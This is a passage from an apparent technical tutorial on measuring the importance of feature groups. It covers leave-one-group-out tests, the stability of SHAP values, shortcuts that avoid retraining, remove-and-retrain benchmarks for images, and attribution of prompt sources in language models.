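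The test concerns the change in loss for a typical case, which can differ in sign from the average change. Suppose removing the notes raises the loss by 1 for a tenth of patients and lowers it by 0.05 for the rest. The average loss rises by 0.055, but the median change is −0.05. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* defines importance scores based on the mean and the median, and finds that confidence intervals for the median need weaker assumptions.

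Lei and colleagues also calculate intervals for the change in error in individual cases. Suppose the full model predicts a stay of 5 days, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 3.5 to 6.5 days, and the reduced model predicts 7 days. If the actual stay falls within that interval, removing the group lowers the absolute error by up to 1 day or raises it by up to 2 days. These ranges have 90 per cent coverage on average across patients, without assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution. They also hold for all features at once, with no correction for multiple tests.

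A significant difference between two fitted models doesn't prove that a feature matters in the population, as an example in *xplainfi* shows. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise, x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, and x₄ is unrelated to everything. The table gives p-values, adjusted for four tests, from random forests on 5,000 simulated cases. The conditional test keeps one trained model and replaces each feature with a knockoff.

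| Feature | Coefficient | LOCO with Wilcoxon test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.11 |
| x₃ | 1 | 4 × 10⁻²²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
| x₄ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 0.40 |

The Wilcoxon test gives overwhelming evidence for x₄, even though x₄ is pure noise. The cause is probably the forest's default settings. The forest considers two features at each split when it has four, but only one when it has three, so the reduced forest is slightly worse whichever feature is missing. The test correctly detects that the two forests differ, but retuning might remove the difference. The conditional test avoids this problem because it doesn't retrain the model. However, it used a t-test here, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues warn that the variance also vanishes at zero for t-tests on conditional scores.

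As of March 2026, *xplainfi* includes all the tests in this example and the Nadeau–Bengio correction. It can remove or shuffle whole groups, train models on one group alone, and calculate SAGE values. The correction works with every method, but researchers have evaluated it mainly for shuffling, and the package warns users who request it with fewer than ten random splits. *xplainfi* gives no formal intervals for SAGE because their coverage is unclear. Another R package, *vimp*, calculates Williamson and colleagues' intervals.

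### Several groups and a minimum drop

Testing many groups makes false positives more likely. If 13 groups are all useless and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49 per cent. Suppose instead that four groups have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. Three common corrections give different results:

| Correction | Thresholds, from smallest p-value to largest | Significant groups |
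|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0125 for all | 1 |
| Holm | 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.05 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | 3 |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false positive. Holm goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold, selecting only the groups before it. It never selects fewer groups than Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and selects that group and every group before it. This limits the expected share of false positives among the selected groups, under some assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. *xplainfi* recommends limiting the chance of any false positive when confirming a finding, and limiting their expected share when exploring.

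Statistical significance also doesn't mean that a group is worth having. With enough patients, a test can detect a drop too small to justify the cost of the notes. Williamson and colleagues therefore allow the analyst to test whether the importance exceeds a minimum β. The test statistic is

(score − β) / standard error

and the result is significant at the 5 per cent level if this is above 1.645. Suppose the notes have a score of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.015, and the hospital needs an improvement of at least 0.03 to cover their cost. The statistic is 0.02/0.015 = 1.33, so the evidence is insufficient, even though the same score is 3.33 standard errors above zero. The hospital should set β before it sees the scores. It still needs separate halves for this test, because the true importance might be zero.

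### How SHAP rankings change between runs

SHAP values need the same scrutiny because most software only approximates them. It fills in absent features from a random sample of background cases and often evaluates only some of the possible feature subsets, so another run can give different values for the same prediction by the same model.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations change between runs. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, with 100 background cases per run. To compare the sources of variation, they changed the seed for the background sample with the model fixed, and separately changed the training seed. They ran each setting five times, giving ten pairs of runs for every case.

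They counted how often the three highest-ranked features differed by more than a baseline, which they obtained by randomly disturbing a common ranking. These are the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data:

| Dataset | Cases | Comparisons above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 24% |

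The changes affected the top feature as well as lower-ranked ones. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. Choosing background cases more carefully lowered this to 32.0 per cent. On the two small datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

The differences between the SHAP values were small, and almost none exceeded the corresponding baseline. Even small differences can change the rankings when several features have similar values, so reporting only the top three features would hide how close the others were. High confidence in a prediction did not guarantee a stable ranking.

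Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the background sample on the small datasets, and less on the large ones. The split between the two sources is approximate because Hwang and colleagues could not control all the randomness in how the software chose feature subsets. Replacing the background cases with a few cluster averages made repeated runs agree much better, but also changed what SHAP was estimating. On Give Me Some Credit, 78 to 90 per cent of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full training data by more than the baseline. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that a ranking is correct.

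### How SHAP rankings change between models

Equally accurate models can have different SHAP values even when the values are calculated exactly, as with the linear models that had two copies of a feature. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets with three random seeds. The paper measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the features, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class.

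The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models but only 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, for example, the main reason given for a high-risk prediction was prior convictions with a boosted tree model and age with logistic regression.

A separate comparison included neural networks. The table shows how often the correlation was below 0.5:

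| Models compared | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree-based | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the kinds of function each class can represent. A linear model can't represent an interaction, so it spreads the effect over other features, and more data won't change this. The high rate for pairs of neural networks needs another explanation, probably their sensitivity to random starting weights.

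The study's strongest claim comes from 20 datasets with identical training and test splits. Two boosted tree models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, whereas a boosted tree model and a logistic regression averaged 0.369. The perfect correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the boosting software uses no random sampling with default settings, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The result doesn't show that the training sample or the tuning has no effect.

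The models also differed in average accuracy, which was 0.792 for logistic regression and between 0.818 and 0.827 for the tree-based models. Even when two models predict the same class, they may give it probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, so SHAP divides different amounts among the features. The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the two types of model, which may have added to the disagreement. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the results show that one model's SHAP ranking can't be treated as a property of the data.

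Both studies ranked single features. Group scores may be more stable, because two laboratory results can swap ranks without changing their group's total. An analyst can check this by recalculating the group scores with new background samples. If the conclusion is about the data rather than one deployed model, the analyst can also recalculate them with retrained models of several classes.

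## Can the cost of retraining be avoided?

Repeating an ablation over several folds, seeds and kinds of model multiplies the number of training runs. With five groups, leave-one-group-out scores require six models, one with all the groups and one without each group. Exact Shapley values based on retraining require 2⁵ − 1 = 31 models, one for every combination of groups except the empty one, where a constant prediction is enough. With ten folds and five seeds, the analyst trains each model 50 times.

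| Groups | Training runs for LOGO | Training runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 550 | 51,150 |
| 14 | 750 | 819,150 |

Retuning each reduced model guards against inflated scores, but it can take far longer than the training itself. A search that tries ten settings with five-fold cross-validation adds 50 runs to every run in the table. If one run takes a minute, LOGO with five groups takes five hours without tuning and more than ten days with it.

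For Shapley values, the analyst can sample random orders of the groups instead of using every order. With ten groups, 20 random orders need at most 181 models instead of 1,023, but the scores contain sampling error. Conditional draws avoid retraining the main model, but they require a good model of the group's values. Four other shortcuts are minipatch ensembles, lazy training, additive models and tabular foundation models.

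### Minipatch ensembles

A *minipatch* is a small random selection of both cases and features. Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, use minipatches to score features in four steps:

1. Draw many minipatches and train a small model on each.
2. For each case, average the predictions of all the models that did not train on that case. This is the full prediction.
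3. Average again, but leave out every model that used the feature of interest. This is the reduced prediction.
4. Subtract the full prediction's loss from the reduced prediction's loss, and average the differences over all cases. Their spread gives a confidence interval.

Only the first step involves training, so scoring a thousand features takes no more training runs than scoring one. The method also needs no separate test set, because for each case, some of the models were trained without it.

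Drawing features one at a time doesn't work well for large groups. In one of their simulations, Zhao and Williamson gave each small model 80 per cent of 60 features. Any single feature is missing from a fifth of the models, but all ten features in a group would be missing from only about one model in a billion. They therefore draw whole groups instead. In their HIV analysis, they trained 2,000 small models, each on 95 per cent of the viruses and five of the 14 groups. If the groups didn't overlap, about 100 models would contribute to each virus's full prediction, and about 64 of those to its reduced prediction.

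The same models can also score pairs of features. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the leave-out scores of two features and subtracts the score for removing both. The result is the overlap defined earlier with its sign reversed, so a positive value indicates interaction.

The main drawback is that the scores describe the ensemble, so a hospital that uses a single boosted tree model can't get that model's LOGO scores this way. Gan and colleagues note that the quantity being estimated depends on the training data, the kind of small model and the size of the minipatches.

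An idealised example shows how much the size can matter. Suppose there are 14 independent groups, and three of them each contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome. Each small model is a linear regression on five groups, with plenty of data. Each group is present in 5/14 of the models, so averaging shrinks its effect to 5/14 of its correct value. Among the models that lack a particular group, each other group is present slightly more often, in 5/13 of them.

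| Score | Useful group | Useless group |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all the other groups | 1 | 0 |
| Minipatches with 5 of 14 groups | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Minipatches with 13 of 14 groups | 0.98 | −0.02 |

The useless group has a negative score because the models without it include the useful groups more often. This probably helps explain the slightly negative scores of the noise groups in Zhao and Williamson's grouped simulation. Larger minipatches reduce the distortion but leave fewer models for the reduced prediction. If 500 models each used 95 per cent of the cases and 13 of the 14 groups, an average of fewer than two models would omit both a given case and a given group. Small minipatches also hide interactions, because a given pair of groups appears in only 11 per cent of models that use five groups.

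Overlapping groups also distort minipatch scores. In the grouped simulation, the three informative groups each scored 0.080 with minipatches, but only 0.052 to 0.054 with retraining. A model retrained without the first group can still use the useful features that the second and third groups share. The minipatch scores for all three groups come from the same models, so each score measures the effect of losing all three groups.

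Minipatch intervals can be narrow and still miss the population importance. Zhao and Williamson counted how often their 95 per cent intervals contained it in the simulation with 60 features:

| Type of model | Minipatch ensemble | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92% | 88% |
| Linear regression | 58.5% | 90% |
| Random forest | 0% to 8% | 57.5% |

Logistic regression matched the way Zhao and Williamson had generated the data. The range for random forests covers three settings, from deliberately crude to fairly strong. Even when they compared the forests' intervals with an approximation of the ensemble's own target, at most 11 per cent of the intervals contained it. Before relying on minipatch scores, an analyst should compare the ensemble's accuracy with that of an ordinary full model and check a few of the groups by retraining without them.

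### Lazy training

For neural networks, an analyst can adjust the full model slightly instead of training a new one. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, call this *lazy training*. It starts from mean replacement, which overstates the importance of a feature that other features could replace, and then estimates how the network would adapt:

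1. Train the full network.
2. In the training data, replace the group's values with their means, and record the errors in the network's predictions.
3. For each case, calculate how much a tiny change in each of the network's weights would change the prediction. These rates of change form the *gradient*.
4. Find the changes in the weights that best correct the errors from step 2, using ridge regression on the gradients.
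5. Add these changes to the weights. Measure the loss on held-out cases with the group's values still replaced, and subtract the full network's loss on the original cases.

Step 4 treats the predictions as a linear function of the weights. This approximation is good only for small changes in the weights, so the ridge penalty λ keeps those changes small. The penalty also determines whether the score is closer to the one from mean replacement or the one from retraining.

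Take the earlier linear example, in which two features have coefficients of 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. After one feature is gone, retraining would raise the other's coefficient by 0.9. Lazy training raises it by 0.9/(1 + λ), which gives these scores in a large sample:

| Penalty λ | Score of the missing feature |
|---|---|
| 0 (same as retraining) | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
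| Extremely large (same as mean replacement) | 1.00 |

Gao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. But confidence intervals shrink at the same rate, so the error may never become negligible by comparison. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes and proves that the error shrinks faster than 1/√n. The proof requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n/log n, which excludes most modern networks.

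They tested the method on images of handwritten eights and nines, using a network with about 42,000 weights and roughly 9,400 training images. That is far from the small networks the theory covers. They treated regions of the image as feature groups and measured the rise in cross-entropy:

| Region removed | Mean replacement | Lazy training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 1.05 | 0.129 | 0.075 |
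| Small square just below the centre | 0.12 | 0.031 | 0.029 |

The small square contains part of the lower loop that distinguishes an eight from a nine. Lazy training came close to retraining for this square, but for the bottom half its score was 1.7 times too high, and mean replacement's was 14 times too high. Singh and colleagues found that both methods' errors grew with the region's importance. This matters for group ablation because removing a large, important group may require weight changes too big for the linear approximation.

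The lazy method saves less time once the search for λ is counted. For the small squares, the final lazy fit took about 4.5 seconds and retraining about 14 seconds on average. But Singh and colleagues excluded from these times the 30 fits they used to choose λ, which took up most of the computing time. If every region needs its own search, the saving disappears once each of those fits takes longer than about a third of a second. Memory can also be a problem, because an exact solution requires a matrix with one row and one column for each case. For the 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, this matrix would take up about two terabytes.

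In another simulation, Singh and colleagues tested ten independent features, one of them useless. Their 5 per cent test wrongly selected the useless feature in 5.9 per cent of runs when the true relationship was linear and 4.7 per cent when it was curved. These rates are reassuringly close to 5 per cent, but the test compares both networks on the same cases, so the usual theory fails at zero importance for the reason given earlier. The simulation also provides little evidence about redundant groups, because when features are independent, the network can't adapt by using others in place of those removed.

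Sun and Raskutti (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-start and Early Stopping*, avoid the linear approximation. They also start with the full model and replace the group's values with their means, but then continue ordinary training and stop early. Their theory covers very wide neural networks and some boosted trees. If training stops too soon, the model hasn't fully adapted to the missing group, and the group's score will usually be too high.

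### Group scores from an additive model

A *generalized additive model* predicts the outcome with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

f(x) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A group's contribution to a prediction is the sum of its curves. If each curve averages zero over the data, the variance of this sum can serve as the group's score. The analyst can calculate the score almost instantly from the fitted curves, and can define new or overlapping groups after training.

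As with SHAP values, the analyst should add the group's curves before taking the variance, because opposing effects within the group can cancel. Averaging the absolute value of the sum instead gives a score in the outcome's own units. In an additive model, each feature's centred curve is also its interventional SHAP value, so this average is the "sum first" score described earlier.

The variance equals the LOGO target under squared error when the predictor is the best possible one and the groups are independent. When groups overlap, it measures how much the fitted model relies on each group. In the earlier example of three linear models with two exact copies of U, each score is half the rise in loss from shuffling, so the copies' separate scores depend on how the model divides its weight between them. Their joint score is 4 in all three models, which matches their joint LOGO target. The additive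 model gives this joint score without retraining, but it can't show that either copy alone could be dropped. The joint score can also be wrong if the group shares information with features outside it.

The calculation also doesn't use the outcomes, so a curve that the model has fitted to noise raises its group's score. Some additive models include extra terms for pairs of features. When a pair spans two groups, the analyst has to choose between counting the whole term for both groups, which resembles ablation, and giving each group half, which resembles the Shapley value.

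### Removing columns from a foundation model's context

A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network trained in advance on many datasets. It makes predictions for a new dataset without changing its weights, by reading labelled cases as context, much as a language model reads examples in a prompt.

To remove the laboratory results, the hospital would delete those columns from both the labelled cases and the new ones, then run the model again. The model predicts from the remaining columns, so the comparison still gives a LOGO score. It requires no training run, and usually no hyperparameter search that could favour the full model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that researchers including Rundel and colleagues (2024) and Olsen and Christensen (2026) have used such models to calculate leave-one-covariate-out scores or Shapley values.

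Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether these models recover the importance of single features accurately. They compared two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and with elastic net, a linear regression that combines the lasso and ridge penalties. Their 48 scenarios covered every combination of:

- 200 or 1,000 training cases;
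- 10 or 50 features;
- correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features;
- four kinds of outcome: linear, with thresholds, with several kinds of curve, or made only of products.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran each scenario 50 times. Some correlated pairs were redundant and affected the outcome only through their average. Others consisted of a useful feature and a proxy, like the cheap test in the earlier example. Three-fifths of the features were pure noise. Because they had chosen the formulas, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could calculate the true importance exactly.

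They compared estimates with each feature's LOGI target, LOGO target and Shapley value for loss, using SAGE to estimate the Shapley values. The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true importance for the curved outcomes, leaving out the noise features:

| Target | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (LOGI) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.87 | −0.03 |
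| With all others (LOGO) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 | −0.04 |

The foundation models had a clear advantage for features on their own, a smaller one for LOGO, and almost none for Shapley values. Elastic net failed because it can't represent curves that rise on both sides of the average. But for linear outcomes, it made the most accurate predictions and found 99.5 per cent of the features with a positive LOGO target.

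### Does reused tuning explain the advantage?

Part of the foundation models' advantage probably comes from the boosted trees' reused settings. A boosted-tree model with a single feature used as many trees as the full model, which makes overfitting likely.

The results for linear outcomes fit this explanation. Analysing each feature alone should have been easy there, but the boosted trees assigned 40 to 60 per cent of the total absolute score to features whose true score was zero. TabPFN-3 assigned these features 3 per cent and TabICLv2 14 per cent. Elastic net was also run with reused settings but assigned these features less than 4 per cent, presumably because a straight line fitted to one feature can't overfit much.

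The foundation models' advantage nearly disappeared with SAGE, which is a further clue because SAGE fits no reduced models. However, SAGE's sampling error could have hidden a real difference, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used SAGE only with ten features. The foundation models also predicted more accurately than the boosted trees for every kind of outcome, so some of their advantage in LOGO scores may be genuine. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison that retunes the boosted trees for each set of features.

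### Where the foundation models did worse

The boosted trees did better in one difficult scenario, with 1,000 cases, 50 features, correlations of 0.9 and an outcome made only of products. Fifteen features had a positive LOGO target, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen took the 15 features with the highest scores for each model and counted how many were correct. On average, the boosted trees found 75 per cent of them, TabPFN-3 found 67 per cent and TabICLv2 found 57 per cent.

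Redundancy makes this task hard for any model. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, removing one loses only 5 per cent of the variance that their product term explains. Chance errors can easily hide such a small loss. Removing both features would lose the whole term, which should be much easier to detect. But Yasenov and Adams-Cohen didn't score groups, and all their features were normally distributed with no missing values. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about hospital data with large feature groups, categorical features and missing test results.

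### The cost of repeated predictions

Foundation models avoid training runs, but each prediction takes more computation than one from a small tree model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that the amount of computation required limited their study. They had TabPFN-3 average four predictions instead of eight, and scored only some of the noise features in scenarios with 200 cases and 50 features. They did not compare the methods' speed.

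Their settings show that the usual difference in cost between re-scoring and retraining can reverse. For ten features, leave-one-out scores required the full model and ten reduced versions, each applied to 2,000 test cases, or 22,000 predictions. SAGE used only 128 test cases, but it averaged over 64 draws for the missing features and at least 128 random orders. Each order includes nine partial sets of features, so SAGE needed at least

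128 × 64 × 128 × 9 ≈ 9.4 million predictions.

Exact Shapley values require deleting columns for every set of the ten features, which would take about 2 million predictions (1,023 × 2,000). Running time isn't proportional to these counts, because the model has to process the labelled cases again after each deletion, while SAGE can reuse the full context. But with only five groups, the hospital could calculate exact Shapley values by running the model on 31 versions of its data, without training or tuning a new model.

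## How are groups removed from images, text and prompts?

Deleting columns works for a tabular foundation model because the model accepts tables of different widths. Most image models accept only a complete grid of pixels, so an analyst who removes part of an image has to fill the gap. Suppose the hospital adds chest X-rays to its data, and an analyst covers the heart with a grey patch. The network may react to the patch itself as well as to the loss of the heart.

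Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this reaction by blacking out patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and giving the results to ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. When they covered parts of a picture of a flatworm, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With a quarter of an image covered, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

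This reaction can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions in four ways, one of them random, and removed the top regions in each ranking. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate under all four rankings. The problem was much smaller for a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into patches and processes each one as a separate token, so the analyst can leave out tokens without filling the gap. Removing regions by the ranking made for the transformer itself then changed its predictions faster than using the other three.

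Words are easier to delete, but many methods replace them with a placeholder token. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and an analyst then scores each word by replacing it with a placeholder. Every score depends on the model's prediction for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in training, that prediction comes largely from chance factors such as the random starting weights.

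### Remove and retrain

Retraining makes the replacement familiar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used it to test attribution methods, which score every pixel by its importance to a prediction. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch.) Their test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

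1. Train a network, and use the attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

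The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy (%) after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower is better because it means the method found pixels that the new networks could not make up for losing.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Top pixels by gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Top pixels by Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
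| Top pixels by Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Top pixels by SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| Top pixels by VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients were popular methods, but removing the pixels they ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both score the pixels in 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

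When a random 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced with grey, ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent without retraining and 63.5 per cent with it. Part of the difference arises because grey pixels were unfamiliar to the original network, and the rest because a new network can learn to classify images from few pixels.

ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied the test to eight methods at five levels with three repeats, which required training 120 networks. It used the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset because so many training runs on ImageNet were not feasible.

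### What ROAR measures

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that retrained networks show which features are important in the dataset, rather than to the network that produced the scores. LOGO scores have the same limitation when used to audit a model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is plausible, though a network can ignore useful pixels. They also acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some redundant information is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

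The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the grey pixels are on the same side as the object. A retrained network can then use their position to get the answer right, which gives the good method a bad score.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where pixels are missing. Accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the full images.

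Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling. Under the new filling, skipping retraining changed the rankings only slightly (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 with the retrained rankings). It also reduced the time to test one method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

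Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, identify a bias that affects both tests. They removed random pixels from photographs of birds, either scattered or in one rectangle, and retrained. Neither choice used any information about a network, but the accuracies were very different:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
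| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can make up for scattered missing pixels. Removing a rectangle also removes the neighbours, much like removing two redundant groups together. Blurring an attribution map makes the removed pixels clump together, but it can't add information about the network. In 81 comparisons, blurring improved the score by lowering the average accuracy 76 times with ROAR and 78 times with ROAD.

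This bias may explain much of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark that compares methods across several settings instead of one.

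Ordinary group ablation avoids the leak through the mask. If the analyst removes the same region from every X-ray, the mask is identical for all patients and can't reveal the outcome. But the region's shape still affects its score, because a compact region leaves less nearby information to replace it.

### Training with random masks

Instead of retraining for every group, an analyst can train one network to predict from any subset of its inputs:

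1. For each training case, choose at random which features to hide.
2. Set the hidden features to zero, and add a second set of inputs that contains a 1 for each visible feature and a 0 for each hidden one.
3. Train the network to predict the outcome, and draw new masks throughout training.
4. To score a group, hide it in the held-out data and measure the rise in loss.

The second set of inputs lets the network distinguish an unknown value from a real zero. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses this design for tabular data.

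With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network's output for each subset approaches the best prediction from that subset. The network can therefore estimate v(S) for every S, and the analyst can calculate LOGO, LOGI and Shapley scores from these estimates.

If the hospital wants to study a network it already has, it can train a second network, or *surrogate*, to reproduce the first one's predictions when some inputs are hidden from the surrogate. Covert and colleagues showed in *Explaining by Removing* that the ideal surrogate gives the original network's average prediction given the visible features, the prediction that defines v_f(S). Like conditional SHAP, a surrogate can therefore give credit to inputs the original network doesn't use.

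In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) used surrogates for images divided into 196 patches. They first chose how many patches would be visible, with all numbers equally likely, and then chose the patches. If each patch had instead had an even chance of being visible, about 95 per cent of the masks would have left between 84 and 112 patches visible, and the network would almost never have trained on a nearly complete image. For group ablation, it makes sense to hide whole groups during training, because the analyst never needs a prediction from part of a group.

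Researchers disagree about whether vision transformers need to be trained with patches missing. Jain and colleagues retrained networks with half the patches missing. This greatly reduced the problems caused by removing patches for ResNet-50 but made little difference to the transformer, so they consider it unnecessary for transformers when the analyst drops tokens. Covert and colleagues found that removal worked well without this training when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but that predictions became increasingly unreliable as more were removed. The two studies used different datasets and mostly different measures. Since feature groups can cover much of an image, training with masks is the safer choice.

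Training on masked inputs can slightly reduce accuracy on complete inputs. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to the training batches, with 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens visible. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

The method assumes that one network comes about equally close to the best possible predictor on every subset the analyst will use. If the network falls further short when a group is missing, that group's score will be too high, as it is with a poorly tuned reduced model. The analyst can check this by training separate networks without one or two of the groups.

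Another assumption is that the masks don't depend on the data. This assumption fails for hospital records if the software uses the same code for a test the analyst has hidden and a test no doctor ordered. The network would then treat a hidden result as a sign that doctors weren't worried about the patient.

### Prompts as groups of sources

Retraining a large language model for every group would usually cost far too much, but many analyses of prompts don't require it. Users often give a model documents along with a question, and the model processes them without changing its weights, so an analyst can delete one document and run the model again. In this setting the groups are called *sources*, and they can be documents, paragraphs or sentences.

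Let Q be the question, C all the sources, and R the model's original response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score of source i as

score = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

The analyst removes a source from the prompt and calculates how probable the original response is without it, rather than having the model write a new response. Suppose a hospital's language model reads a patient's records and explains why a drug was stopped. If the explanation has a probability of 0.20 with all the records and 0.02 without the discharge letter, the letter's score is log(0.20/0.02), or about 2.3.

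The score measures reliance rather than accuracy, because R is whatever the model wrote. If the model misread the letter, the letter can still score highly. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this kind of attribution *contributive*, in contrast to *corroborative* attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement. To measure a source's contribution to accuracy, an analyst could replace R with the correct answer and average the rise in cross-entropy over many questions when the source is removed.

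Leave-one-out scores require one run for each source plus one with the full prompt, which is expensive for long documents. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts:

- **Reusing calculations:** Most language models process text from left to right, so the results for everything before the deleted source stay the same. Storing them made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast.
- **Starting with large groups:** The analyst scores whole paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and scores sentences only within those. In one dataset, paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentences' scores.
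- **Using a smaller model:** A small model from the same family calculates how probable the large model's response is. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.
- **Rescoring the best candidates:** The small model removes sources with low scores, and the large model scores the rest.

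Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and their scores matched the exact ones better than earlier approximations did. However, starting with paragraphs may discard both paragraphs when two state the same fact, because removing only one of them changes little.

### Random ablations and interactions between sources

ContextCite removes many sources at once and works out their separate effects with a regression:

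1. Create at least 32 shortened prompts by keeping or deleting each source with equal probability.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original response for each prompt, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), the *log-odds*.
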